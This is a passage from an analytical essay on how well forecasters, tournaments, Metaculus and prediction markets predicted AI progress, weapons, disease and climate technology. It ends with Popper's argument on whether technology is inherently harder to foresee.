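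Mathematicians were no better prepared. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to a large set of mathematical problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Six weeks later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is one of the Millennium Problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that 20 years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Problems.

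### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasts of AI revenue for 2026 were again too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

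Use of AI at work also grew faster than expected, though by a smaller margin. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. In one of the earliest such forecasts, a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, wrote that AI would not yet have raised GDP growth. But assuming no change would have led to the same forecast, so being right here is little evidence of skill.

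The answer also depends on what counts as an effect of AI. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, mostly through company spending on equipment and software. Most of the forecasts were instead about AI making workers more productive. Murphy and colleagues also found that AI's overall effect on jobs was still small in 2025, though companies may have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

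### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known predictions were too optimistic, especially those of company leaders. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that checks prominent claims, had settled five predictions by September 2026. The only one that came true was that an AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Of the four that failed, Elon Musk had predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't measure how accurate these people usually are.

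Todd finds that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic overall. Someone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the authors count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If a partial hit counts as half, predictions made up to 2024 scored highest on companies and their products (75%) and lowest on geopolitics and investment (both 38%). Many of the misses came true later. For example, the 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

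A hit rate of 48% is hard to judge as good or bad, because the authors deliberately chose events that seemed unlikely and gave no probabilities. They also grade their own predictions, and five of the ten latest verdicts were partial hits, the category that leaves the most room for generous grading.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay overestimated some developments and underestimated others. In a 2026 interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he agrees that he expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and AI propaganda to become far more widespread than it seems to be. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, and he puts the actual number in the billions. He was roughly right that developers would stop relying on bigger models and let models run for longer before answering.

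### Mostly too slow

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. But the difference between experts and superforecasters is small. Murphy and colleagues found the two groups mostly agreed in 2025, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters' median time horizon was slightly longer than the experts'. Both groups had also underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

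Forecast accuracy depended much more on the kind of question than on the kind of forecaster. For all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the median year-ahead forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change, and the largest error was 20 percentage points. The researchers' median date for AI to solve major open problems in mathematics was 28 years too late. People forecasting a benchmark could start from the latest score, but nobody had a similar measure of how close AI was to solving its first major open problem.

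These misses are correlated because test scores, revenue and new theorems all depend partly on how fast the underlying models improve. A forecaster who underestimated that pace would have been too low on nearly every question. For the same reason, anyone who now corrects for the recent errors by expecting faster progress everywhere would be wrong everywhere if progress slowed.

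## How did one tournament do on AI, weapons, disease and climate?

The forecasts of wars, epidemics and AI described so far came from different people answering different kinds of questions, which makes them hard to compare. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the same people forecast AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate technology under the same rules. They expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. Their forecasts about nuclear weapons look much better, but mostly because the main question was about a disaster that didn't happen.

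### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute mainly wanted estimates of the chance that a catastrophe would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. Nobody can score those estimates for decades, so the institute also asked about nearer events. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), one of the organisers says every participant had to answer the catastrophe questions and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

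The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The institute usually gives the split as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the numbers. The usual split must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered a question about nuclear catastrophe.

There were four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
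2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise theirs again.

Participants could earn money for persuading others as well as for being accurate, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. The format may have contributed. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls often waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details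 in the meantime. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were not typical of their fields either. Williams, who wrote up the disease and biological weapons questions with the institute, counts only 14 experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students. The organisers recruited partly through groups that study threats to humanity's survival. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives such threats unusual weight.

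### AI went faster and climate technology slower

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The total seems to count each date as a separate question, since many questions asked about several years.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI:

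| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants expected too little even though the best MATH score had just far exceeded the forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021.

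The percentages make the benchmark forecasts look worse than they were. A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of the result presumably means the chance of a score at least that high. A forecaster whose median estimate was exactly right would then have given the result only a 50% probability. By that standard, the experts were close on QuALITY, but the superforecasters were far off on all three benchmarks.

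The Olympiad result has a different problem, because the question asked in which year AI would win gold and could only have an answer by 2025 if AI won early. Other questions about dates were still open, including when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, for which the experts' median forecast was 2038 and the superforecasters' was 2050. The first batch of results will therefore leave out any AI milestones that arrive late. This doesn't affect the benchmark questions, which had fixed dates.

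Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The errors were much larger for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Plants captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The world's plants could already capture roughly 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

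Forecasters usually made the opposite errors about solar panels and batteries, which had long cost records they could have extended. There was much less data on hydrogen equipment, and the amount of carbon captured depends on whether anyone pays to build large plants.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in all six cases. This made them more accurate on AI, as in the later forecasts Todd scored, but less accurate on climate technology. Expecting faster progress in every field would therefore not have corrected the tournament's technology forecasts.

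### Nuclear and biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2024. The median forecast was 1.5% among superforecasters, 2% among nuclear experts (only four of whom answered), 3.3% among general existential-risk specialists, and 2% among about 480 members of the public. No such event happened, so every group had a nearly perfect Brier score of about 0.001 or less.

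The forecasters disagreed about the base rate for the use of nuclear weapons. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one use in 77 years, which implied a chance of about 2.8% of another in the 26 months between the end of the tournament and the end of 2024. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which left a base rate of zero and no obvious way to turn it into a probability. Forecasters also disagreed about whether Russia's war in Ukraine had made the next two years unusually dangerous. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. The result can't show which choice was best, because all of them implied that the event was unlikely.

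Two other nuclear questions were about quantities that change slowly. Every group's median forecast correctly had nine countries with nuclear weapons in 2024, the same number as in 2022. The superforecasters expected 12,700 warheads in total, the usual public estimate for 2022. The estimate for 2024 was about 12,100, so their forecast was about 5% too high.

The tournament had 14 questions about biological risks. Four were about whether a biological weapon would kill more than 1,000 or more than 100,000 people, with separate questions for attacks by states and by anyone else. Williams reports that most forecasters used a base rate of zero for these, except for a state killing at least 1,000 people, which Japan did in China during the Second World War. No attack on this scale is known to have happened between the tournament and the end of 2024. Other questions covered laboratory leaks, assassinations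 and the number of countries with biological weapons programmes.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many of the 38 decided questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters could score well on these by expecting nothing to happen, regardless of what they knew about weapons.

Natural disease hardly featured in the first results. Of the questions due to be settled in 2024, one was about deaths from malaria, which is a continuing disease rather than a new outbreak. Another was about the arrival of an mRNA vaccine for something other than a coronavirus, which is really a technology milestone. The organisers asked about catastrophic pandemics in separate surveys and kept those questions out of team discussions, in case participants came up with dangerous ideas.

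Participants discussed the chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their most common base rate was 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecast a lower chance because medicine has improved. Even at the base rate, the chance by the end of 2024 was only about 0.7%, so two years without such an event are almost no evidence of whether these forecasts were good.

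### Why simple rules beat most individuals

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. The educated members of the public whom the institute surveyed scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

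Comparing forecasters with simple rules is more informative about the subjects than comparing forecasters with each other. Individual superforecasters and experts generally beat neither a no-change forecast nor trend extrapolation.

The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. If an event has never happened, a no-change forecast gives it a 0% chance and gets a perfect score whenever it doesn't happen. A sensible forecaster who gives it a 2% chance scores slightly worse. The no-change forecast must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, but it would have been almost exactly right about carbon capture and the number of nuclear states. A different mix of questions could have reversed the overall result.

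Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. There is weak evidence that the median was slightly better than a no-change forecast, and no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

As in the epidemic ensembles, taking the median limits the damage from one extreme forecast. Suppose five people forecast the chance of an event at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20%, and it doesn't happen. Their average Brier score is about 0.008, nearly all of it from the 20% forecast. The median forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. But if almost everyone makes the same mistake, the median will be wrong too, and most participants expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

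### Accuracy on near events and fear of distant ones

The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help to show whose long-run forecasts to trust, because the two groups disagreed widely about human extinction. The median expert gave it a 6% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. They disagreed most about the dangers that people might create:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts in that field | Superforecasters |
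|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered or natural pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |

The experts' pathogen figure comes from only seven people. The two groups may have agreed on asteroids because scientists can calculate a base rate from a long record of past impacts.

The most accurate short-run forecasters were about as worried as the rest. Correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

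The optimists and pessimists often made similar short-run forecasts, so the results could hardly favour either side, but that doesn't mean both are equally likely to be right about 2100. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those who worried most about AI also tended to worry more about pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that general beliefs about how fragile the world is influenced their answers, and a benchmark score in 2024 can't test those beliefs.

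Wording also greatly affects estimates of such small probabilities. One commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to an experiment in the public survey. When the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the wording may affect them less, but the experiment didn't test them.

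### Comparing unlike questions

The same people forecast AI and weapons under the same rules, but the questions were of different kinds. Participants had to predict how far a fast-moving technology would get for AI, while for weapons they mostly had to decide how close to zero a probability should be. Their better scores on weapons are therefore weak evidence that war is easier to forecast.

If a nuclear weapon had killed more than 1,000 people in 2023, that one event would have led readers to conclude that forecasters were as bad at predicting war as at predicting AI. The superforecasters had put the chance at 1.5%, so their Brier score would have been 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.95 they received for giving AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025.

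Two years without a nuclear attack, like a year without a pandemic, are little help in judging who estimated the risk well. That outcome was only about 2% more probable if the chance of an attack was 1.5% than if it was 3.3%. The Olympiad gold result is more useful for comparing forecasters, because the experts had given it nearly four times as high a probability as the superforecasters had.

A fairer test would have included wars that did start. Fighting broke out in Sudan in April 2023 and in Gaza that October, but the decided questions covered nuclear and biological weapons, not new conventional wars. The tournament also began after Russia invaded Ukraine and more than two years after COVID-19 appeared, so it could not test whether its forecasters would have foreseen either.

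The evidence on technology is also thin. The four AI results all depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The AI results and the two climate technology results together show that the same people can be much too cautious about one technology and much too hopeful about another.

More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is about the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, and both groups expected about two. If they are right, a forecast of no emergencies will be wrong, whereas forecasters could do well on the nuclear attack question by expecting no attacks. The 2030 results will also cover hydrogen costs, carbon capture and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave a 9% chance that he will say so, and the superforecasters gave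 1%.

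## Do forecasting sites and markets do worse on technology?

Forecasting sites have often recorded worse Brier scores on AI and technology than on politics. Part of the gap comes from the questions rather than the forecasters' skill. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, technology forecasts had worse raw scores than war forecasts but beat the base rate by about as much. But the Manifold figures have serious flaws, and nobody has yet run a comparison that would settle the question.

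### The dispute over Metaculus

In March 2023 Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected Metaculus' scores for *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. The site's community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, had an average Brier score of 0.126 on all yes-or-no questions but 0.237 on those in the artificial intelligence category. The AI score, based on only about 50 resolved questions, was barely better than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would get.

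About 36.5% of the AI questions resolved "yes", so someone who always said 36.5% would have scored 0.365 × 0.635, or about 0.232. Against that baseline, the community's skill score on AI was 1 − 0.237/0.232, or about −2%. Metaculus has since reported that roughly 30% of the questions on its main feed resolve "yes". Always saying 30% would score 0.21, which implies a skill score of about 40% for the site as a whole. So the crowd seemed to know less about the AI questions, which were also closer to even odds.

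But the overall figure of 0.126 makes the gap look too large, because it includes groups of related questions posted together, while the AI category had no yes-or-no groups. When Grilo left the groups out and averaged over evenly spaced dates, the scores were 0.151 for all questions and 0.230 for AI. Most other categories averaged between about 0.04 and 0.30, so AI was among the worse subjects but not an extreme case. The published figures have also changed. A later commenter looked up the overall score for the same period and found 0.092.

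Metaculus also published a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result away from 50%. It was much better on AI:

| Forecast | All questions, average over time | AI questions, average over time | All questions, six months before the outcome | AI questions, six months before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.126 | 0.237 | 0.127 | 0.240 |
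| Metaculus Prediction | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.109 | 0.119 |

Both forecasts used the same people's answers. If the difference between them is real, the crowd knew something useful about AI that the simple median didn't capture, and the poor score was partly due to how the answers were combined. But the six-month figures for AI come from only 21 questions. If the score on a single question worsened from 0.1 to 0.8, the average would move by 0.03.

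Metaculus (2023) replied that May in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which pooled four AI-related categories to get 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. On the yes-or-no questions, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. Metaculus argued that 0.207 was far better than chance. Even someone who knew every event's exact probability would score worse than that on any question with a true chance between about 30% and 70%.

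The reply also included a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right and randomly drew outcomes for the 64 questions many times. The community scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The forecasts could therefore have been well calibrated, but this result isn't evidence of much foresight.

The numerical questions provide better evidence of skill. People spread their probability over a range of values, and the scoring rule averages the Brier score over every threshold in the range. The community's error was 0.096, 44% lower than the 0.172 that someone would get by treating every value in the range as equally likely. But that baseline is very weak. If the best score on a benchmark is already 60%, nobody thinks next year's best score is as likely to be 5% as 65%. A forecast that assumed no change or extended the trend would have been harder to beat.

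Grilo's finding holds in a weaker form. The crowd knew something about AI, but its yes-or-no forecasts scored worse than the site's average, even on the larger set of questions. Metaculus suspected that AI questions were intrinsically harder. The advantage of the weighted forecast is less certain, since it shrank to 0.025 on the larger set. If the two forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, chance could easily produce a gap of that size over 64 questions.

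It's also unclear how much the dispute was about technology. The AI categories included questions on export bans, funding for AI companies, new laws and the popularity of research topics, so some of the crowd's errors may have been about politics or business.

### AI forecasters scored by topic

More recent scores by subject come from AI models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models a main set of 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, with summaries of news published before each question's outcome. A second set of 130 questions, from October to December, used news collected on the day each question opened, to exclude later information. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score on the main set, though many newer models have since overtaken it.

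| Subject | Questions in main set | o3's Brier score | Questions in second set | o3's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and governance | 112 | 0.120 | 46 | 0.087 |
| Healthcare and biology | 31 | 0.092 | 13 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 45 | 0.149 | 18 | 0.166 |

All 12 models did worse on science and technology than on politics in the main set, and 11 did in the second. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models answered the same questions using the same news, so a few surprising outcomes would have hurt all of them.

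Ten of Metaculus' best human forecasters answered some of the same questions and showed the same pattern. Their median score was 0.005 on health, 0.017 on politics and 0.163 on science and technology. A score of 0.163 means the stated probability was about 40 percentage points from the outcome, compared with 13 points for a score of 0.017. But only 12 of these questions were about science and technology, and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst misses were.

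Lu does not report how often the answer was "yes" in each subject, so we can't calculate skill scores. The questions also have little to do with wars and pandemics. One health question was whether the US Department of Agriculture would close a recall of liquid egg products by October, and one politics question was about the timing of a debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Forecasters who are good at such questions may still be bad at predicting an invasion or a new virus.

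Newer tournaments have not filled this gap. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 questions from early 2026 on subjects including geopolitics, health, technology and AI. But its main scores adjust for the difficulty of each question, so they can't show which subject is hardest.

### When a market price isn't a probability

Prediction markets have far more data. Le's study of Kalshi and Polymarket covers 327,000 contracts and measures calibration with a single number, the slope.

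A slope of 1 means that prices match how often events happen. Prices are too close to 50% if the slope is above 1, and too close to 0% or 100% if it is below 1. Le corrects prices with the formula that the Good Judgment Project used to make its combined forecasts more extreme, but uses the slope in place of 1.5.

On Kalshi, the slope depended on both the subject and the time left:

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before | Two to seven days before | More than a month before |
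|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

In the week before the outcome, a political contract priced at 70 cents implies about an 83% chance, while a finance contract at the same price implies about 71%. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, though less so, with an average slope of 1.31.

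Le suggests that political markets attract confident supporters of both sides, whose bets partly cancel out and keep the price near the middle. On Kalshi, larger political trades came with worse calibration, which fits this explanation. But Polymarket showed no clear sign of the same effect, and the data don't identify the traders.

The six subjects include neither health nor technology. On Polymarket, technology launches are in a large "Other" group with celebrity news. The study also doesn't separate war from the rest of politics. Slopes varied a lot between political topics, ranging from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration, so we can't assume that war markets have the same bias as election markets.

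A badly calibrated market can be more accurate than a well-calibrated one. Suppose a political market gives 70% to events that happen 83% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.13² + 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.16. A sports market that correctly gives 50% to evenly matched teams is perfectly calibrated, but its expected score is worse, at 0.25.

Prices in political prediction markets may be distorted, but they still seem to contain a lot of information. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, examined 188,509 resolved markets on Polymarket from November 2022 to December 2025. Their prices had a skill score of 40% overall. Politics had the highest score of any subject, at 57%, and sports had the lowest, at 26%.

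Part of the political advantage may come from exchanges splitting an election into a separate yes-or-no market for each candidate. Suppose there are ten candidates. Giving each of them a 10% chance would score 0.09. A trader who knows only that eight of them have no chance, and gives the other two 50% each, would score 0.05. That is a skill score of 44%, even though the trader has no idea which of the two will win. A market on a single technology milestone has no obvious losers to raise its score in this way.

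### Markets on technology and war

A few analyses separate technology or war from other subjects. The most detailed is *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, which calculated skill scores for 100 topics on Manifold. The baseline for each topic was the share of its markets that resolved "yes". The study checked prices three days after a market opened, halfway through its life and three days before it resolved. The raw Brier scores in the table are calculated from the published skill scores and base rates.

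| Topic | Markets | Resolved "yes" | Brier score three days after opening | Skill three days after opening | Skill halfway | Skill three days before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.171 | 25% | 38% | 67% |
| Health | 357 | 34% | 0.186 | 17% | 26% | 56% |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.181 | 17% | 31% | 64% |
| Technology | 5,394 | 32% | 0.185 | 15% | 32% | 65% |
| Geopolitics | 780 | 21% | 0.152 | 9% | 26% | 63% |
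| Wars | 1,191 | 21% | 0.152 | 9% | 34% | 70% |

Measured by skill, early forecasts were slightly better for technology than for war, but the war forecasts were slightly better by the halfway point and remained so near the end. The early Brier scores make technology look harder to forecast than war, but the war markets resolved "yes" less often, which made a low score easier to get.

Early skill varied more among topics within technology than between technology and war. It was 31% for markets about ChatGPT, 23% for OpenAI, 11% for AI safety and 7% for Tesla. An average for "technology" therefore depends heavily on which markets people created.

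A reader pointed out a serious flaw in the study. It excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, which nobody could have known when the early forecasts were made. Suppose a market asks whether one country will attack another this year, and the attack comes four days after the market opens. The market resolves at once, so the study drops it. Excluding sudden attacks probably makes war forecasts look better than they were. The author tried to fix the problem, found it harder than expected and decided to withdraw the post.

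Leaving out unresolved markets causes a similar problem for technology. As with the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, a market with a distant deadline can have resolved by now only if the milestone came early. Markets also have different horizons. Three days after opening, one may be two weeks from its outcome and another two years. At that stage, markets that took about a year to resolve were hardly more accurate than the base rate, so a topic with more long-running markets would have looked harder to forecast for that reason alone.

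Real-money exchanges give conflicting results. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports average Brier scores halfway through a market's life. On Polymarket, science, technology and health markets scored 0.103, better than the 0.163 for elections and geopolitics. On Kalshi they scored worse than elections and geopolitics, at 0.192 compared with 0.161. Each exchange had fewer than 40 markets in the combined science, technology and health group, and the two exchanges asked different questions.

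Those scores come from Brier.fyi, a site that compares prediction platforms. In *Calibration City*, its developer, wasabipesto, describes having been reluctant to publish average scores for platforms or categories because the questions differ so much. Brier.fyi instead finds markets on different platforms that ask the same thing. According to *Project Themis* (wasabipesto, 2023), two markets are equivalent if differences in their rules would change the probability by no more than 1%. By the time the site launched, it had linked 931 markets this way, and Metaculus did best on scientific topics. This method can show which platform is better at forecasting science, but not whether science is harder to forecast than war, because no question about a war is equivalent to a question about a computer chip.

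AI also attracts much less trading than some other subjects. In an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket published in Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, bank failures and epidemics, with $3.8 billion in trades, but only dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million. Many of the AI markets were of little use for planning. For example, Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model depend on a ranking by users' votes rather than on how well models perform set tasks.

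Asterisk's analysis found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant link for shorter ones. Since many important technology questions take years to resolve, a poor score on them could mean that few informed people traded. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021 also had little trading, like the more recent flu and measles markets. They averaged only $8,000 in trades, and one gave a 3% chance to a rise in German cases that the Omicron variant soon caused.

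### The comparison nobody has run

A fair test would have the same forecasters answer questions about war, disease and technology that are alike in everything except the subject. It could work as follows:

1. **Pair similar kinds of question.** Compare the start of a war with the emergence of a disease or a technology milestone, and battle deaths with hospital admissions or benchmark scores.
2. **Choose the questions at random.** Draw them from lists compiled in advance, such as pairs of rival states, known families of virus and goals that engineers have published. This stops organisers from picking the most dramatic questions in one subject and the safest in another.
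3. **Fix the horizon.** Collect forecasts at set times, such as 30, 180 and 365 days before a deadline. Score all the questions at the deadline, including those where the event happened early.
4. **Match the base rates.** Compare only events that past records make about equally likely, without using the outcomes of the test itself.
5. **Use the same baseline.** Measure skill against a base rate for events, and against both no change and the recent trend for quantities.

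The test would need many questions. Suppose the events have a base rate of 20%, so that always forecasting 20% earns a Brier score of 0.16, and forecasts typically differ from the base rate by 20 percentage points. If forecasters have ten percentage points less skill on technology than on war, their Brier scores on the two subjects differ by only 0.016. Each subject would need about 800 independent questions for that difference to be twice the standard deviation that chance would produce. If the difference in skill were 20 points, each would need about 200.

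Existing data fall well short of this. Metaculus' spring tournament had the same forecasters answer questions on many subjects over similar periods, but its 297 questions were spread over 17 categories. Lu had 45 questions on science and technology. Manifold has thousands of markets on technology and more than a thousand on war, but their horizons and base rates differ. Many also depend on the same few events, and a thousand markets about Ukraine are much less informative than a thousand about unrelated conflicts.

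Researchers could start with the trading records that Le used. These contain prices at every horizon, so researchers could pick out the technology and conflict markets, match their base rates and calculate skill scores. This would not correct for bias in which questions get asked, since exchanges list whatever people want to bet on.

AI could make a larger, purpose-built test affordable. In one trial, AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later resolved them. An estimated 96% of the questions were clear enough to verify, and about 95% of the answers were correct. AI models could also do the forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that they already beat the general public but still trailed the best human forecasters in the comparisons available by May. In Metaculus' spring tournament, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by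 a margin that could have been due to chance.

The hardest step would be matching base rates for inventions, because researchers would first have to agree on a reference class for each one.

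## Is technology harder to foresee in principle?

Nobody has run a fair test of whether technology is inherently harder to forecast, so the claim rests on theory, and the theoretical arguments are mixed. Technology forecasts are limited in particular because nobody can predict the content of an idea that nobody has had. But there is a different limit on predicting when wars will start, and a severe one on predicting how many people a war or an epidemic will kill.

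### Popper's argument

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who aimed it at theories such as Marx's that claim to have found the laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets it out in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow.
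3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So history can have no theory comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the search for laws of history fails.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second step, that no one can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. His reason is that anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation by extending the trends in population and resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

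The argument rules out predicting an idea's content. Someone who explained in 1900 exactly how a transistor works would have invented the transistor. But it doesn't rule out predicting that somebody will find an idea, or roughly when. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and a forecaster in 2025 could estimate the chance of a proof by 2030 without knowing how the proof would work. People can even describe some inventions in outline before anyone can build them. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before physicists made one, though he wrongly imagined that they would keep exploding for days.

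Popper also objected to forecasts that extend a trend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a trend is not a law, because it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. This is a good objection to Malthus, who treated his trends as certain. It is weaker against a forecast given as a range, because forecasters can use past data to check how often trends break and widen the range to match, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. Popper accepted that some limited social predictions were possible, such as what an economy will do under stated conditions.

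If his argument ruled out technology forecasts in general, it would also rule out many forecasts of war and disease. The death toll of the next pandemic depends partly on vaccines that nobody has designed yet, and the course of the next war depends partly on weapons and tactics that nobody has tried. The argument applies more directly to technology only because the event being forecast is itself new knowledge, whereas a virus can start to spread without anyone discovering anything.

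### Does a technology happen only once?

Popper contrasted history with the solar system, where astronomers can predict eclipses because the planets repeat the same movements with little outside interference. People often contrast technology with wars and epidemics in a similar way. Wars and epidemics recur, so forecasters can calculate a base rate, but the opening of the first commercial fusion plant is a one-time event with no base rate.

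But every war also happens only once, and forecasters have to choose which past wars to compare it with. They can choose a reference class for a technology in the same way. The tests of cost trends treated dozens of technologies as one class, and the geothermal researchers used the record of similar technologies to forecast newer ones.

Researchers also disagree on which wars to count. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) puts the two world wars in the same class as the other 93 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated history many times, assuming that the risk of a large war never changes. About 11% of the simulations had a burst of large wars as intense as the one from 1914 to 1939, and 62% had a lull at least as long and quiet as the one after 1940. The lull since the Second World War is therefore weak evidence that the world has become safer,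 and it would have to last about another century to be strong evidence. On these assumptions, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

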